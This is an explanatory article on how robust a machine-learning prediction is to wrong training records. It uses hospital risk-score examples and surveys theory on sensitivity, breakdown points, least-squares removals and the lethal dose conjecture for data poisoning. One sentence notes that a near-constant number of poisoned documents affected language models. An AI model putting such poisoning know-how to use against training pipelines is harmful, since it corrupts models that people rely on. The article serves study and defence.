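# Whether a machine-learning prediction survives a few wrong data points, and how its sensitivity to the data is measured

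## The question, its terms and a small worked example

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer program derives from past cases and applies to new ones. A hospital might give the program the records of a thousand former patients, including whether each one later deteriorated, and use the resulting model to sort new patients into "high risk" and "low risk". Some of the old records will be wrong. A clerk may have entered a diagnosis under the wrong name, or a patient who died at another hospital may have been recorded as recovered. A doctor who relies on the model's prediction for one new patient therefore has reason to ask whether a few such errors could have determined it.

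The question can be about robustness or sensitivity. Robustness has a yes-or-no answer, which is whether the prediction would stay the same if up to a stated number of training records were wrong. Sensitivity is how far the model's output would move if the records changed by a stated amount. People often use the two words interchangeably, but measuring one doesn't necessarily determine the other.

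### The terms

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023) use the following notation in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*. The training set D holds n records, each with features (such as age, blood pressure and diagnoses) and a label (the outcome). A learning algorithm A turns D into a model f, so f = A(D), and the model gives a new case x the prediction ŷ = f(x). They count every step an analyst takes from D to f as part of A, including cleaning the data and choosing the model's settings. This broad definition is right for this subject because a wrong record can affect the prediction through any of those steps.

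Most classifiers first compute a score, s(x), such as an estimated probability of deterioration. The model then outputs "high risk" if the score is above a threshold t. The distance between the score and the threshold, m = |s(x) − t|, is the margin.

Many algorithms also use random numbers during training, so two runs on the same data can give different predictions for the same patient. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, treat the case of a fixed random seed separately from that of a new seed for each retraining. With a fixed seed, the same data set always gives the same model, so any change in the prediction must come from the data.

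A corrupted observation is a training record that is wrong, by accident or by design. The design case has its own name, data poisoning, and much of the vocabulary comes from there. Gao and colleagues define what an adversary with a budget of b records may do, and their list covers honest mistakes just as well:

- Insertion puts up to b records into the training set that do not belong there.
- Deletion takes up to b genuine records out.
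- Alteration replaces up to b records with arbitrary ones.
- Relabelling changes the outcome of up to b records and leaves their features alone.

Errors of several kinds can occur together, so counting them requires a rule. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) define the number of errors as the smallest number of records that must be modified, added or removed to turn one data set into another. Replacing one record with another therefore counts as one error, although it could also be described as a deletion plus an insertion.

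Relabelling is a special case of alteration, so a prediction that survives any two alterations also survives any two relabellings, but the reverse need not hold. Meyer and colleagues let the user narrow the permitted errors further by specifying which records may be wrong and by how much. For example, the user might specify that only women's salaries in a pay data set are in doubt, and allow an upward change of at most $10,000 in each. A claim of robustness means little without a description of the errors it covers.

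Errors in the record of the patient being assessed are a separate subject, because they change the model's input but not the model itself. *Leakage-Controlled Structure-Preserving Augmentation and Template-Aware Evaluation for Bangla Symptom-Based Disease Prediction* (2026) tests errors of this kind. With only 30% of a patient's recorded symptoms left in the input, the best of five models reached 41.2% accuracy.

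### Radius and sensitivity in symbols

Write B_k(D) for the collection of all data sets within k corruptions of D, and s_D(x) for the score that the model trained on D gives to case x. The two central quantities are then:

- Robustness radius: r(x) = the largest k such that A(D′)(x) = A(D)(x) for every D′ in B_k(D).
- Sensitivity: S_k(x) = the largest value of |s_D′(x) − s_D(x)| over all D′ in B_k(D).

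Both belong to one prediction. The same model can have a radius of 40 for one patient and 0 for the next.

Published figures can differ by one because papers use different conventions. Gao and colleagues define robustness as the smallest number of changed records that makes the prediction wrong, which for a correct prediction is the radius plus one. They set it to zero for a prediction that is already wrong. The radius does not depend on whether the prediction is correct, so a wrong prediction can have a large radius.

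D already contains the errors, and the clean data set is unavailable. But if at most two records in D have wrong labels, the clean data set is within two relabellings of D, so a radius of 2 guarantees that it would have given the same prediction. For insertions and deletions the direction reverses, because a spurious record is corrected by deleting it and a missing record by inserting it.

*Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists the names used for these quantities in the literature on differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. Local sensitivity is how far the output can move from its value on the data set in hand, as in S_k above. Global sensitivity is the furthest the output can move starting from any data set. Inverse sensitivity is the number of corruptions needed to bring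 the output to a given target value, which is the radius defined in terms of that target.

When a model predicts an amount and there is no threshold, we can still ask whether the prediction is robust, yes or no, by setting a tolerance for how much it may change. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a model that proposes a salary of $73,000 for a new employee. Plausible corrections to the training data could move that figure to anywhere from $68,000 to $83,000, so the prediction is robust at a tolerance of $10,000 but not at $5,000.

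### An eleven-neighbour vote

A nearest-neighbour classifier is about the simplest model for illustrating these ideas. To classify a new patient, it finds the k most similar patients in the training set and takes their majority label. Suppose k is 11, and 8 neighbours are labelled "high risk" and 3 "low risk". The score is the share of high-risk neighbours, 8/11, and the threshold is 1/2.

Now let errors creep into the labels, in the most damaging way, so that each one turns a high-risk neighbour into a low-risk one.

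| Relabelled neighbours | High risk | Low risk | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 0.727 | high risk |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 0.636 | high risk |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.545 | high risk |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.455 | low risk |

Two relabellings leave the prediction standing and three overturn it. The radius is 2.

Calculating from the sensitivity gives the same number. Relabelling one neighbour moves the score by 1/11, or about 0.091. The margin is 8/11 − 1/2 = 5/22, or about 0.227. Dividing the margin by the change per error gives 2.5, so the prediction survives two errors, but a third can change it.

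Jia and colleagues prove in general that if the leading label has s_a votes and the runner-up has s_b, the prediction survives any ⌈(s_a − s_b)/2⌉ − 1 corrupted records, where the brackets round up to a whole number. For 8 votes against 3, this is ⌈2.5⌉ − 1 = 2. They add one to the gap if the tie-breaking rule favours the current winner, but this makes no difference with two labels and an odd number of voters. The proof works because one bad record can corrupt at most one vote.

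That fact holds only while the number of neighbours stays at 11. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) distinguishes a direct influence, where the bad record is among the neighbours, from an indirect influence, where the bad record changes the prediction without being among them. Indirect influence can occur when the analyst picks the number of neighbours by trying several values on the training data. A few wrong records far from the patient may change the choice from 11 to 5, and the majority among the five nearest patients may well be different. This is why the choice of settings counts as part of A.

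### When the division gives only a lower bound

The division works by simple addition. Suppose that a single corruption can never move the score by more than c, whatever data set it starts from. Then k corruptions move it by at most kc, and the prediction stands as long as kc is smaller than m. This gives

r(x) ≥ ⌈m/c⌉ − 1.

In the relabelling example, the two sides of the inequality are equal because each relabelled high-risk neighbour moves the score by exactly 1/11 towards the threshold and the movements add up. Usually at least one of these conditions fails, and the true radius is larger than the bound.

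When records are deleted rather than relabelled, the radius can be much larger than the 2 that the formula guarantees. If a high-risk neighbour is deleted, the twelfth most similar patient takes their place. If the ten patients next in line are all high risk, deleting three high-risk neighbours leaves the vote at 8 to 3. The 21 most similar patients include 18 high-risk ones, and someone would have to delete at least 13 of them to produce a low-risk majority, so the radius is at least 12. Insertions can also do less harm than the worst case. If the three low-risk neighbours are the three furthest away, the first three planted low-risk records only replace them. It then takes six insertions to change the majority, so the radius is 5.

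So the bound is loose whenever c describes the most harmful possible record and the actual records are less harmful, or when the effects of several errors overlap. It can also be loose because the largest movement is away from the threshold.

Measuring c only at the data set in hand can lead to a worse mistake in the opposite direction, overestimating the radius. For example, a score might be the median length of stay of five similar patients, whose stays were 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 days, with a threshold of 5 days. Altering any one figure leaves the median at 1, so the measured sensitivity to one error is zero, and the division suggests that no number of errors could matter. But altering two of the ones to 9 gives 1, 1, 9, 9, 9, which raises the median to 9, so the radius is 1. The first error leaves the median unchanged but makes it possible for a second to move it past the threshold. A sensitivity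 measured one record at a time from a single starting point is therefore only an extrapolation when applied to groups of errors, and guarantees nothing about their effect.

### How the two properties come apart

A patient's score can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 after one error and still be above a threshold of 0.5, so the prediction is robust to that error even though the score is very sensitive to it. Another patient's score may fall only from 0.505 to 0.495, but this changes the prediction. Someone who reads only the risk category would worry more about the second patient, while someone who uses the percentage, perhaps to weigh the risk against a drug's side effects, has more reason to worry about the first.

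A model can have a large radius and low sensitivity and still be inaccurate. For example, a program that labels every patient "high risk" without consulting its training data has an infinite radius and zero sensitivity. A large radius is therefore little reason to favor a model unless it also predicts well. In *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) likewise call an algorithm with constant output perfectly stable and statistically meaningless. They study how much accuracy an estimator must give up to reach a given level of stability.

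### Chance errors, chosen errors, and how many

The radius is a worst-case measure. For every k, it is based on the k corruptions that would do the most damage, and accidental errors will seldom be those. Suppose the eleven neighbours belong to a training set of 1,000 patients. Wrong labels on any three of the eight high-risk neighbours are enough to overturn the prediction. If three of the 1,000 records are mislabelled at random, the chance that all three are among those eight is 56 in about 166 million, or roughly one in three million. Even 20 random relabellings, 2% of the data, would flip this prediction only about once in 3,000 times.

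Sensitivity shows the same contrast. Relabelling the most harmful record moves the score by 1/11, while relabelling a random one moves it by 1/1,000 on average, because 989 of the 1,000 records have no vote. Chakraborty and colleagues formalise this distinction as worst-case stability, which limits the effect of every record, and average-case stability, which limits only the mean effect.

"Random" can mean more than one thing. Iverson and colleagues rank three adversaries by strength. The weakest picks records at random and replaces them with fresh draws from the same population, so the data change but none are false. A stronger one also picks records at random, but fills in values from some other source fixed beforehand, much as a miscalibrated instrument would. The strongest inspects the whole data set before choosing both the records and their new values. Real errors in hospital records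 probably fall somewhere between these cases. They are rarely malicious, but they are not evenly spread. One clinic may code a disease wrongly for years, and because its patients resemble one another, its errors can land on the same neighbourhood far more often than independent errors would.

The number of errors can be fixed, say at three records, or it can be a fixed fraction of the training set and grow with it. In Meyer and colleagues' spam filter example, inspecting a sample suggests that up to 2% of the emails are mislabelled, so k = 0.02n, which is 20 errors in 1,000 records and 2,000 in 100,000. The fraction is often the more realistic assumption, because errors mostly enter at some rate per record typed, but it is also much harder to withstand.

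In the neighbour vote, even a unanimous result of 11 to 0 survives only five relabellings, which is half a percent of the data with 1,000 records and five in a million with a million records. More data may make such a model more accurate, but it cannot tolerate more than five errors unless the number of neighbours grows as well. Other methods can tolerate more errors as the data set grows. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) prove in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* that ordinary least squares, the standard way of fitting a linear relation, withstands with high probability the removal of any set of records that is small compared with n, and that it fails when the removed set is a fixed proportion of n. Gao and colleagues find a similar divide for classification, between budgets that grow more slowly than the data set (as its square root, for instance) and budgets that grow in proportion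 to it.

### Where the ideas come from

Statisticians had both concepts by the end of the 1960s. Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis contained what later became the influence function, a first-order estimate of how a fitted result would change if one observation had slightly more or less weight. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) describes it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. A derivative gives the slope of a curve at only one point, and Hampel recalled in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005) that the technique had always needed some indication of how far from the starting point the straight-line approximation could be trusted. The simplest one he could think of was the distance at which the estimator becomes infinite, which he included in the thesis as the breakdown point.

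His rule of thumb was that, under mild conditions, linear extrapolation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. The example of the five hospital stays involves the same problem of how many errors there can be before a local slope is no longer usable.

Hampel's definition concerned very large samples. In 1983, David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a version for finite samples, which Davies and Gather (2005) state as a formula in *Breakdown and groups*. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction k/n such that replacing k of the n observations with arbitrary values can move the estimate without limit. For the mean it is 1/n, because changing a single value can move the mean by any amount. For the median it is about one half. Donoho and Huber also gave a version in which bad values are added to the good ones instead of replacing them,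 as *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) describes. In that version, the mean's breakdown point is 1/(N+1) for N good observations, which *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes is the worst possible value.

The robustness radius applies the same idea, but the estimate only has to cross a threshold rather than go to infinity. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, so under a literal reading of the breakdown point, its estimator never breaks down. The median of the five stays breaks down only when three figures are wrong, but two were enough to flip the prediction. Davies and Gather also show that a high breakdown point may mean little by itself. They cap the size of an ordinary least-squares slope at n, which gives an estimator with a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible.

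Machine-learning researchers came to sensitivity through a different question, which was when a model that fits its training data will also do well on new cases. Chakraborty and colleagues trace the use of stability for this purpose to papers by Rogers and Wagner in 1978 and Devroye and Wagner in 1979. Nearest-neighbour rules were among the early examples of stable methods. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2001) defined a stable learner as one whose solution changes little when the training set changes a little. In *Stability and Generalization* (2002), they used several versions of this property to derive limits on the error for new cases, including for classifiers that threshold a score. That work aimed to bound the average error over new cases, and researchers only later asked whether one patient's prediction would survive three bad records.

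### What different kinds of evidence can settle

One can read the radius for the eleven neighbours from a table, but nobody can try every combination of errors for a model with thousands of parameters and a million records. Even a thousand records contain about 166 million possible sets of three. Researchers therefore approach the radius in different ways.

If a search for damaging records finds three relabellings that flip the prediction, the radius is at most 2, and anyone can confirm this by retraining the model. A search that finds nothing proves little, since a better search might have succeeded. A lower bound on the radius requires a certificate, which is a proof that no damaging set of a given size exists. In the neighbour vote, the theorem guarantees a radius of at least 2 and the table shows a failure at 3, so the radius is exactly 2. For larger models, the two bounds usually differ,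 and the true radius lies somewhere between them.

Retraining a model on varied samples of the data shows how much its score varies when chance decides which records are in the training set. The bootstrap is the best-known way to do this. The resulting distribution of scores measures sensitivity to ordinary variation, but it can miss a rare combination of records that changes the score a lot. Mathematical theory can show how the number of tolerable errors grows with the size of the data set, provided that the data meet the theorem's assumptions.

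Experiments can measure sensitivity by planting errors in the training data and observing the effect. *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* (2026) describes the usual design, in which researchers corrupt a rising percentage of the values in a cleaned training set, retrain the model each time, and record its performance on a clean test set. This shows how one kind of error affected one model's performance, averaged over many cases. The average can stay about the same while individual predictions change, if about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

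## What theory says about robustness, sensitivity and the size of the data set

It is easy to count how many errors a prediction survives in the eleven-neighbour vote, but nobody can do this for most models. Mathematicians can still sometimes prove how the number must change as the data set grows. Their theorems mostly concern simple quantities, such as a mean or the coefficients of a regression. They are relevant to prediction because a model's score is usually an estimate of this kind, and the decision depends on whether the score is above or below a threshold.

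### Distance from the truth and distance from the clean answer

Suppose a fraction η of n records are wrong. Let θ* be the true value of some quantity, and let θ̂(X) and θ̂(Y) be its estimates from the clean data X and the corrupted data Y. Classical robust statistics bounds the distance between θ̂(Y) and θ*. Iverson and colleagues instead bound the distance between θ̂(Y) and θ̂(X). They call the largest such distance, over all data sets Y that differ from X in at most ηn records, the empirical sensitivity of the estimator. This is S_k with k = ηn, applied to any estimate and not only to a patient's score.

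A doctor who wonders whether correcting the records would change a prediction is asking about empirical sensitivity. A limit on this sensitivity also gives a classical guarantee that the corrupted estimate is close to the truth. If the clean estimate is within *a* of the truth and corruption can move it by at most *b*, the corrupted estimate is within *a* + *b* of the truth. A classical guarantee gives a much weaker limit on sensitivity, because two estimates that are each within *a* of the truth can be 2*a* apart if they lie on opposite sides of it.

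For the median, the classical robustness guarantee gives a much larger bound on the effect of one wrong record than the shift that actually occurs. The median of n draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 typically lies within about 1/√n of the population's centre. If a fraction η of the records are wrong, the guarantee is that the median still lies within the order of η + 1/√n. With one wrong record, η is 1/n, so the guarantee implies only that the median moves by at most the order of 1/n + 1/√n. The 1/√n term dominates this bound and is as large as ordinary sampling error, while the actual shift is only of order 1/n.

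The proof sorts the values, with the middle one in position m. If k values change, the new median must lie between the old values in positions m − k and m + k, because k changes cannot move it further. Near the centre of a normal sample of 10,001 records, neighbouring values are about 0.00025 apart, while the median's typical error is about 0.0125, fifty times as much.

The distance between the values in those two positions depends on the data. In the earlier list of hospital stays (1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 days), it is 8 days for k = 2. The bound that Iverson and colleagues prove therefore holds for most samples from a normal population, not for every list of numbers.

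### One data set, every data set and typical data sets

The hospital stays also illustrate the sensitivities used in differential privacy. If a stay can last only 1 to 9 days, the median's local sensitivity to one change is 0 for the list above. Its global sensitivity is 8, because one change to the list 1, 1, 1, 9, 9 can raise the median from 1 to 9. The inverse sensitivity of the original list for a target of 9 is 2. Iverson and colleagues define a population's empirical sensitivity as the average local sensitivity over the data sets the population would produce.

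Privacy engineers need the global figure because they hide each person's contribution by adding random noise to a published statistic, and the noise has to be large enough for any data set they may hold. Someone checking one prediction needs only S_k(x), the local figure for k errors together. If S_k(x) is smaller than the margin, the radius is at least k. An average over data sets can't replace this check, because even if most data sets of a given kind have low sensitivity, the one in hand may be an exception.

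### The least sensitivity an accurate estimate can have

One might hope to design an estimator that is accurate and hardly moves when records change. Iverson and colleagues prove a limit to this for estimating the mean of a normal population with d measurements per record, each with variance 1 and independent of the others. Any estimator whose typical error on clean data is of the best possible order, √(d/n), must have an empirical sensitivity of at least the order of

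η + √(ηd/n)

for some value of the true mean.

The η term comes from false data that look like a real change. Suppose an adversary picks 1% of the records at random and adds a small fixed amount δ to one measurement in each, which raises the average of that measurement by 0.01δ. The data would look almost the same if the whole population had risen by 0.01δ, and no statistical test can reliably tell the two cases apart when the number of altered records is at most of order √n. An accurate estimator has to follow a real change, so it follows the fake one too. For larger numbers of errors, the proof instead matches samples from two populations whose means differ by η. With high probability, the matched samples differ in at most ηn records, so an adversary can turn one into the other.

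The term √(ηd/n) appears even when every record is genuine. Any accurate estimate varies from sample to sample, with a variance of order d/n. If the sample is divided into 1/η blocks of ηn records, and one block at a time is replaced with fresh draws from the same population, the resulting changes must together account for the whole variance. A typical block therefore accounts for a variance of at least order ηd/n, so replacing it shifts the estimate by at least order √(ηd/n).

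These sources of movement correspond to different adversaries. Iverson and colleagues rank three, and the weakest, who only swaps records for fresh draws, is enough to produce √(ηd/n). Against this adversary, the ordinary mean has no η term, because that term requires false values. When errors are few, an adversary who picks records at random and shifts them by a preset amount can produce the η term. The proof for larger numbers of errors uses an adversary who looks at the records first. The strongest adversary, who sees everything before choosing, can produce both terms.

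With k = ηn errors, η is larger than √(ηd/n) when k exceeds d and smaller when k is below d. For n = 10,000 records and d = 25 measurements, one error makes η 0.0001 and √(ηd/n) 0.0005, while 400 errors make them 0.04 and 0.01. The estimate's ordinary sampling error is around 0.05. These figures all omit the theorem's constants, so they are useful only for comparison with each other.

Iverson and colleagues show that an estimator by Chen, Ding, Majid and McKelvie comes within logarithmic factors of this limit. It searches for plausible clean data sets that differ from the corrupted one in at most ηn records, but the search takes too long to be practical. A faster version has a sensitivity of order η + √(η√(d/n)). In the example with 25 measurements and 1% of 10,000 records wrong, this is about 0.032, compared with 0.015 for the slow version. Nobody knows yet whether a fast algorithm can match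 the slow one.

Iverson and colleagues prove a similar result for estimating a proportion, which is closer to a risk score. If an estimate of the share of patients who deteriorate is accurate to the order of 1/√n whatever the true share is, then changing a fraction η of the outcomes can move the estimate by at least the order of η on average. A model that estimates risk accurately must therefore be sensitive to a fixed percentage of wrong labels.

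### What stability costs in accuracy

Chakraborty and colleagues study the same conflict by requiring that one changed record move the estimate by no more than β, then calculating the best accuracy that remains possible. Worst-case stability applies this limit to every record in every data set, so β bounds the global sensitivity. Average-case stability limits only the mean effect of changing a record, but it must also hold in every data set.

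For data within a fixed range, an estimator can be made stable up to a point without losing accuracy, but requiring more stability than that makes it much less accurate. Suppose hospital stays last between 0 and 30 days. Changing one record then moves the average of n stays by at most 30/n days. If the analyst requires an estimate that moves by at most half as much, 15/n days, the worst-case typical error is 7.5 days however many records there are, according to an exact formula derived by Chakraborty and colleagues. The best available estimator in this case moves the sample average halfway towards the midpoint of 15 days, so if every patient stays for 30 days, the estimate is 22.5 days.

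When extreme values are possible, achieving the usual accuracy requires a much larger β under worst-case stability than under average-case stability. Suppose the analyst knows only that the average squared value is at most r². Under worst-case stability, β has to be of order r/√n, so one record must be able to move the estimate about as much as sampling error does. Under average-case stability, a β of order r/n is enough. A rare extreme record can still have a large effect, but most records have very little.

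The last example is the closest to predicting an outcome for one patient. It estimates the height of an unknown curve at a single point from noisy data with one feature. The accuracy lost by requiring stability depends on a smoothness index ν. For ν = 1, roughly a curve with a limited slope, the best accuracy requires a sensitivity β of order n^(−2/3) under worst-case stability. An average over n^(2/3) nearby patients has about this sensitivity. That is around 460 patients out of 10,000, or 10,000 out of a million.

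The eleven-neighbour vote can never survive more than five wrong labels, but this limit rises if the number of neighbours grows with the data set. If the number grows as n^(2/3) and the margin stays at 0.2, dividing the margin by the change per error gives about 90 tolerated errors in 10,000 records and about 2,000 in a million. The tolerated fraction still falls, from 0.9% to 0.2%, because accurate prediction requires the neighbourhood to become a smaller part of the data set as the data set grows.

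Under average-case stability, β of order 1/n is enough in this example too. But average-case figures can be hard to obtain. Chakraborty and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no test can establish whether an algorithm is stable on average over data from an unknown population, so an analyst may have to rely on what is known about how the algorithm is built.

The accuracy lost by making an estimator stable in the worst case is closely related to the accuracy lost by making it private. If changing one record can move an estimate by at most β, then adding Laplace noise of scale β/ε gives differential privacy at level ε. Conversely, if a private estimator has a limited range, averaging its output over its own noise gives a stable estimator. Chakraborty and colleagues use these conversions to turn limits on the accuracy of private estimates into limits on the accuracy of stable ones, and the reverse.

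### How many removals least squares can withstand

Least squares fits a linear formula with one coefficient for each of p features. Azar and colleagues study how far the coefficients can move when someone removes the k most damaging records out of n. Their main theorem does not require the true relation to be linear. It does require independent records, features and outcomes without heavy tails, and features that are not nearly redundant. With high probability, the largest possible change in the coefficients is then at most a constant times

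(k/n)·log(en/k) + (1/n)·√(kp·log(en/k)),

where log is the natural logarithm and e is its base, about 2.718.

Apart from the logarithms, this is the formula that Iverson and colleagues found for the mean. With η = k/n and d = p, their formula, η + √(ηd/n), becomes k/n + √(kp)/n. Iverson and colleagues prove that no accurate estimate of a mean can do better than this when points are altered, while Azar and colleagues prove that least squares does no worse when points are removed. Azar and colleagues conjecture that their bound is also the best possible, up to logarithms.

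The theorem covers all coefficients at once. The change in a single patient's score depends only on how the coefficients move along that patient's feature vector, and for any direction fixed in advance, the part of the bound containing p disappears. The patient's score therefore moves by at most the order of (k/n)·log(en/k) times the length of the feature vector.

Azar and colleagues distinguish four cases, according to whether k and p are much smaller than n or proportional to it.

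| Records removed (k) | Features (p) | Largest change tends to zero | Full-data coefficients approach the best linear ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| much smaller than n | much smaller than n | yes | yes |
| much smaller than n | proportional to n | yes | no |
| proportional to n | much smaller than n | no | yes |
| proportional to n | proportional to n | no | no |

The two middle rows show again that stability and accuracy are different properties. A regression with 1,000 features and 10,000 records may hardly change when a few records are removed, although the theorem requires p/n to be below some constant. Its coefficients can still be quite inaccurate because there are too few records per feature. With few features and many records, the coefficients can be almost exactly right, but removing the worst 5% of the records can still move them by an amount that more data will not reduce.

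A stricter requirement is that the change should be no larger than the error the coefficients would have anyway, which is of order √(p/n). Removing k records causes a change of order (k/n)·log n or less, ignoring the part with p. Setting the two equal gives k = √(np)/log n, and Azar and colleagues prove that least squares keeps the error rate of the full data set for k well below this value. For p = 25:

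| Records (n) | √(np)/log n | As a share of the records |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 54 | 0.54% |
| 1,000,000 | about 362 | 0.036% |

With a hundred times as much data, the number rises less than sevenfold and the fraction falls to a fifteenth of its earlier value. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so the table shows only the rate of growth, and 54 is not an estimate of how many bad records a regression on 10,000 patients can withstand.

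If k is small, these theorems guarantee that removing any k genuine records will not overturn the result, but they do not limit how far k false records can move it. Changing one outcome to a large enough value can move a least-squares coefficient by any amount, just as it can move a mean. A training set that already contains such a value does not look like a sample from a light-tailed population, so a theorem that assumes light tails does not apply to it either.

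### A fixed number and a fixed fraction

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) seem to contradict these guarantees in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*. They conclude that sensitivity to dropping data does not disappear in large samples, even if the model is correct and there are no outliers. They also find published economic results that reverse when less than 1% of the sample is removed.

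The two conclusions apply to different growth rates of k. Broderick and colleagues remove a fixed fraction α of the data. In a regression with one feature, removing record i changes the slope by about x_i·e_i/(nσ²), where x_i is the feature, e_i is the amount by which the fitted line misses the outcome, and σ² is the variance of the feature. Each record's effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the number of records removed, k = αn, grows in proportion to n, so the total effect approaches a constant. If k stays fixed or grows more slowly than n, the total effect tends to zero.

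The bound for a single direction shows the same pattern:

| Records (n) | Removed (k) | Fraction removed | (k/n)·log(en/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.056 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.056 |

Azar and colleagues also prove that, for least squares, the change from removing a fixed fraction of the records stays above a positive constant as n grows. The proof assumes normally distributed features and a truly linear relation with independent noise. The constant contains an expression that Broderick and colleagues had derived for one feature from a first-order approximation. Azar and colleagues prove it as a lower limit on the exact change, for any number of features. In simulations with 1,000 records and one feature, a guaranteed upper limit on the change was at most 1.3 times this lower limit for removals of up to 5%, so the formula is close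 to the exact change there. With 200 features, the upper limit became too loose for a useful comparison once about 3% of the records were removed.

Whether a change of constant size reverses a conclusion depends on how far the estimate is from the threshold. Broderick and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the size of the change that would reverse the conclusion, and the noise, σ_ψ, is the standard error multiplied by √n, which does not shrink as data accumulate. To first order, removing a fraction α of the data moves the estimate by at most √(α(1−α)) times the noise. For α = 1% this factor is about 0.1, so as far as the approximation holds, removing 1% of the data cannot reverse a conclusion with a signal-to-noise ratio above 0.1 at any sample size.

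A statistically significant coefficient can still change sign when a small fraction of the data is removed. A coefficient of 0.005 estimated from a million records with a noise of 1 has a standard error of 0.001. It is five standard errors from zero, so few analysts would doubt its sign. For normal data, the formula in Azar and colleagues puts the effect of removing a small fraction α of the records at roughly α·log(1/α), which is 0.007 for α = 0.1%. This is larger than the signal-to-noise ratio of 0.005, so removing the most damaging thousand records would reverse the sign. Broderick and colleagues saw this kind of fragility in simulations with 5,000 records that followed the fitted model exactly. The sign of the slope was easiest to reverse where the noise was largest.

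The number of removals that least squares can tolerate depends on how much the prediction is allowed to change. If the change must stay below sampling error, the guaranteed number grows roughly as √n. If the change only has to tend to zero as n grows, the number of removals can grow at any rate slower than n. If only the decision has to stay the same, and the score is a fixed margin from the decision threshold, least squares can tolerate losing a small enough constant fraction of the data, so the number grows in proportion to n. This last criterion is usually the relevant one for a doctor who acts only on the risk category.

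### The lethal dose conjecture

Classifiers more complicated than a linear formula rarely permit this kind of calculation. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a general rule based on how much data a task requires. Suppose that the most data-efficient learner needs q clean records to predict a given case accurately. They conjecture that with a training set of n records, some of them possibly poisoned, no defence can tolerate more than the order of n/q poisoned records and still guarantee accuracy for that case. (The paper writes N for the size of the training set and n for the number of clean records needed.)

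A simple defence shows why n/q is a natural quantity. It divides the training set into n/q parts of q records each, trains a model on each part, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Each part is just large enough for an accurate prediction. One bad record affects at most one part, so the vote can withstand bad records in somewhat less than half of the parts. If the conjecture is true, no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

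The conjecture applies to one case at a time, and the dose can vary widely between patients. In a training set of 100,000 records, the dose would be on the order of 2,000 for a patient with a common condition that a good learner can recognise from 50 examples. It would be on the order of 20 for a patient with a rare condition, if the learner needs 5,000 records to include enough similar patients. Both doses grow in proportion to the size of the training set if the task stays equally difficult.

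This fits the results for regression, where a prediction with a fixed margin can survive the removal of a small constant fraction of the records. It may also fit the difference Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody found between budgets that grow more slowly than the data set and budgets proportional to it. A learner that must keep becoming more accurate needs more and more records, so q rises and the tolerable fraction, 1/q, falls towards zero.

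The conjecture is about the best possible defence, and common methods can do much worse. The eleven-neighbour vote, for example, counts only eleven records however large n is. Experiments in which a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to affect language models of several sizes therefore do not refute the conjecture.

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists two tasks for which the conjecture has been proved: bijection uncovering, where the learner must discover a one-to-one matching between inputs and labels, and instance memorization, where it must remember each input's label separately. In a memorization task with 1,000 equally common types of patient, where no type gives any information about another, a learner needs about 1,000 records to expect to see any given type once. A training set of 100,000 contains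 about 100 patients of that type, and an adversary who adds slightly more than 100 records of the same type with a contradictory label can outnumber them. The number needed is of the order of 100,000/1,000, as the conjecture predicts. Most medical prediction is different, because a model learns about one patient from others who are only partly similar.

The 2023 paper also warns against adding up the doses for individual cases to estimate how much harm an attacker could do overall. The poisoned records that would cause a wrong prediction for one patient may differ from those that would cause one for another, and a single set of records might not be able to do both. Treating the attacks as independent could therefore exaggerate the damage from indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. This objection does not apply to the question of whether one patient's prediction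 survives.

### Assumptions that real data break

The least-squares theorems assume that records are independent draws from one population, but hospital records often aren't. One patient may account for ten admissions, and patients at the same clinic share doctors, equipment and coding habits. If 10,000 records come from 100 clinics of equal size, removing 1% of them can mean removing one clinic entirely, and the model may have learned something from that clinic that it couldn't learn from the others. Azar and colleagues found that one economic data set was fragile because its records were correlated, with the influential observations concentrated in a few countries and years.

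The theorems also assume light tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution. Medical costs and lengths of stay often violate this assumption because a few patients stay for months. Azar and colleagues warn that with heavy tails, least squares can be fragile even when k and p are both tiny compared with n. The proof requires every large subset of the data to resemble the whole, and this fails if a handful of extreme records contain much of the information. Azar and colleagues attribute the fragility of a second economic data set to such records.

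A third requirement is a well-conditioned design, in which no feature is nearly a combination of the others. Suppose a model uses two blood-pressure readings with a correlation of 0.99. The data contain plenty of information about patients whose readings are both high or both low, but hardly any about patients with one high and one low. The lower limit on the change, which Azar and colleagues prove for fixed fractions, depends on the direction of the patient's features. Here it is about 14 times as large for a patient whose readings disagree as for one whose readings agree, at the same distance from the average. Two patients with equal margins can therefore have very different radii under the same model.

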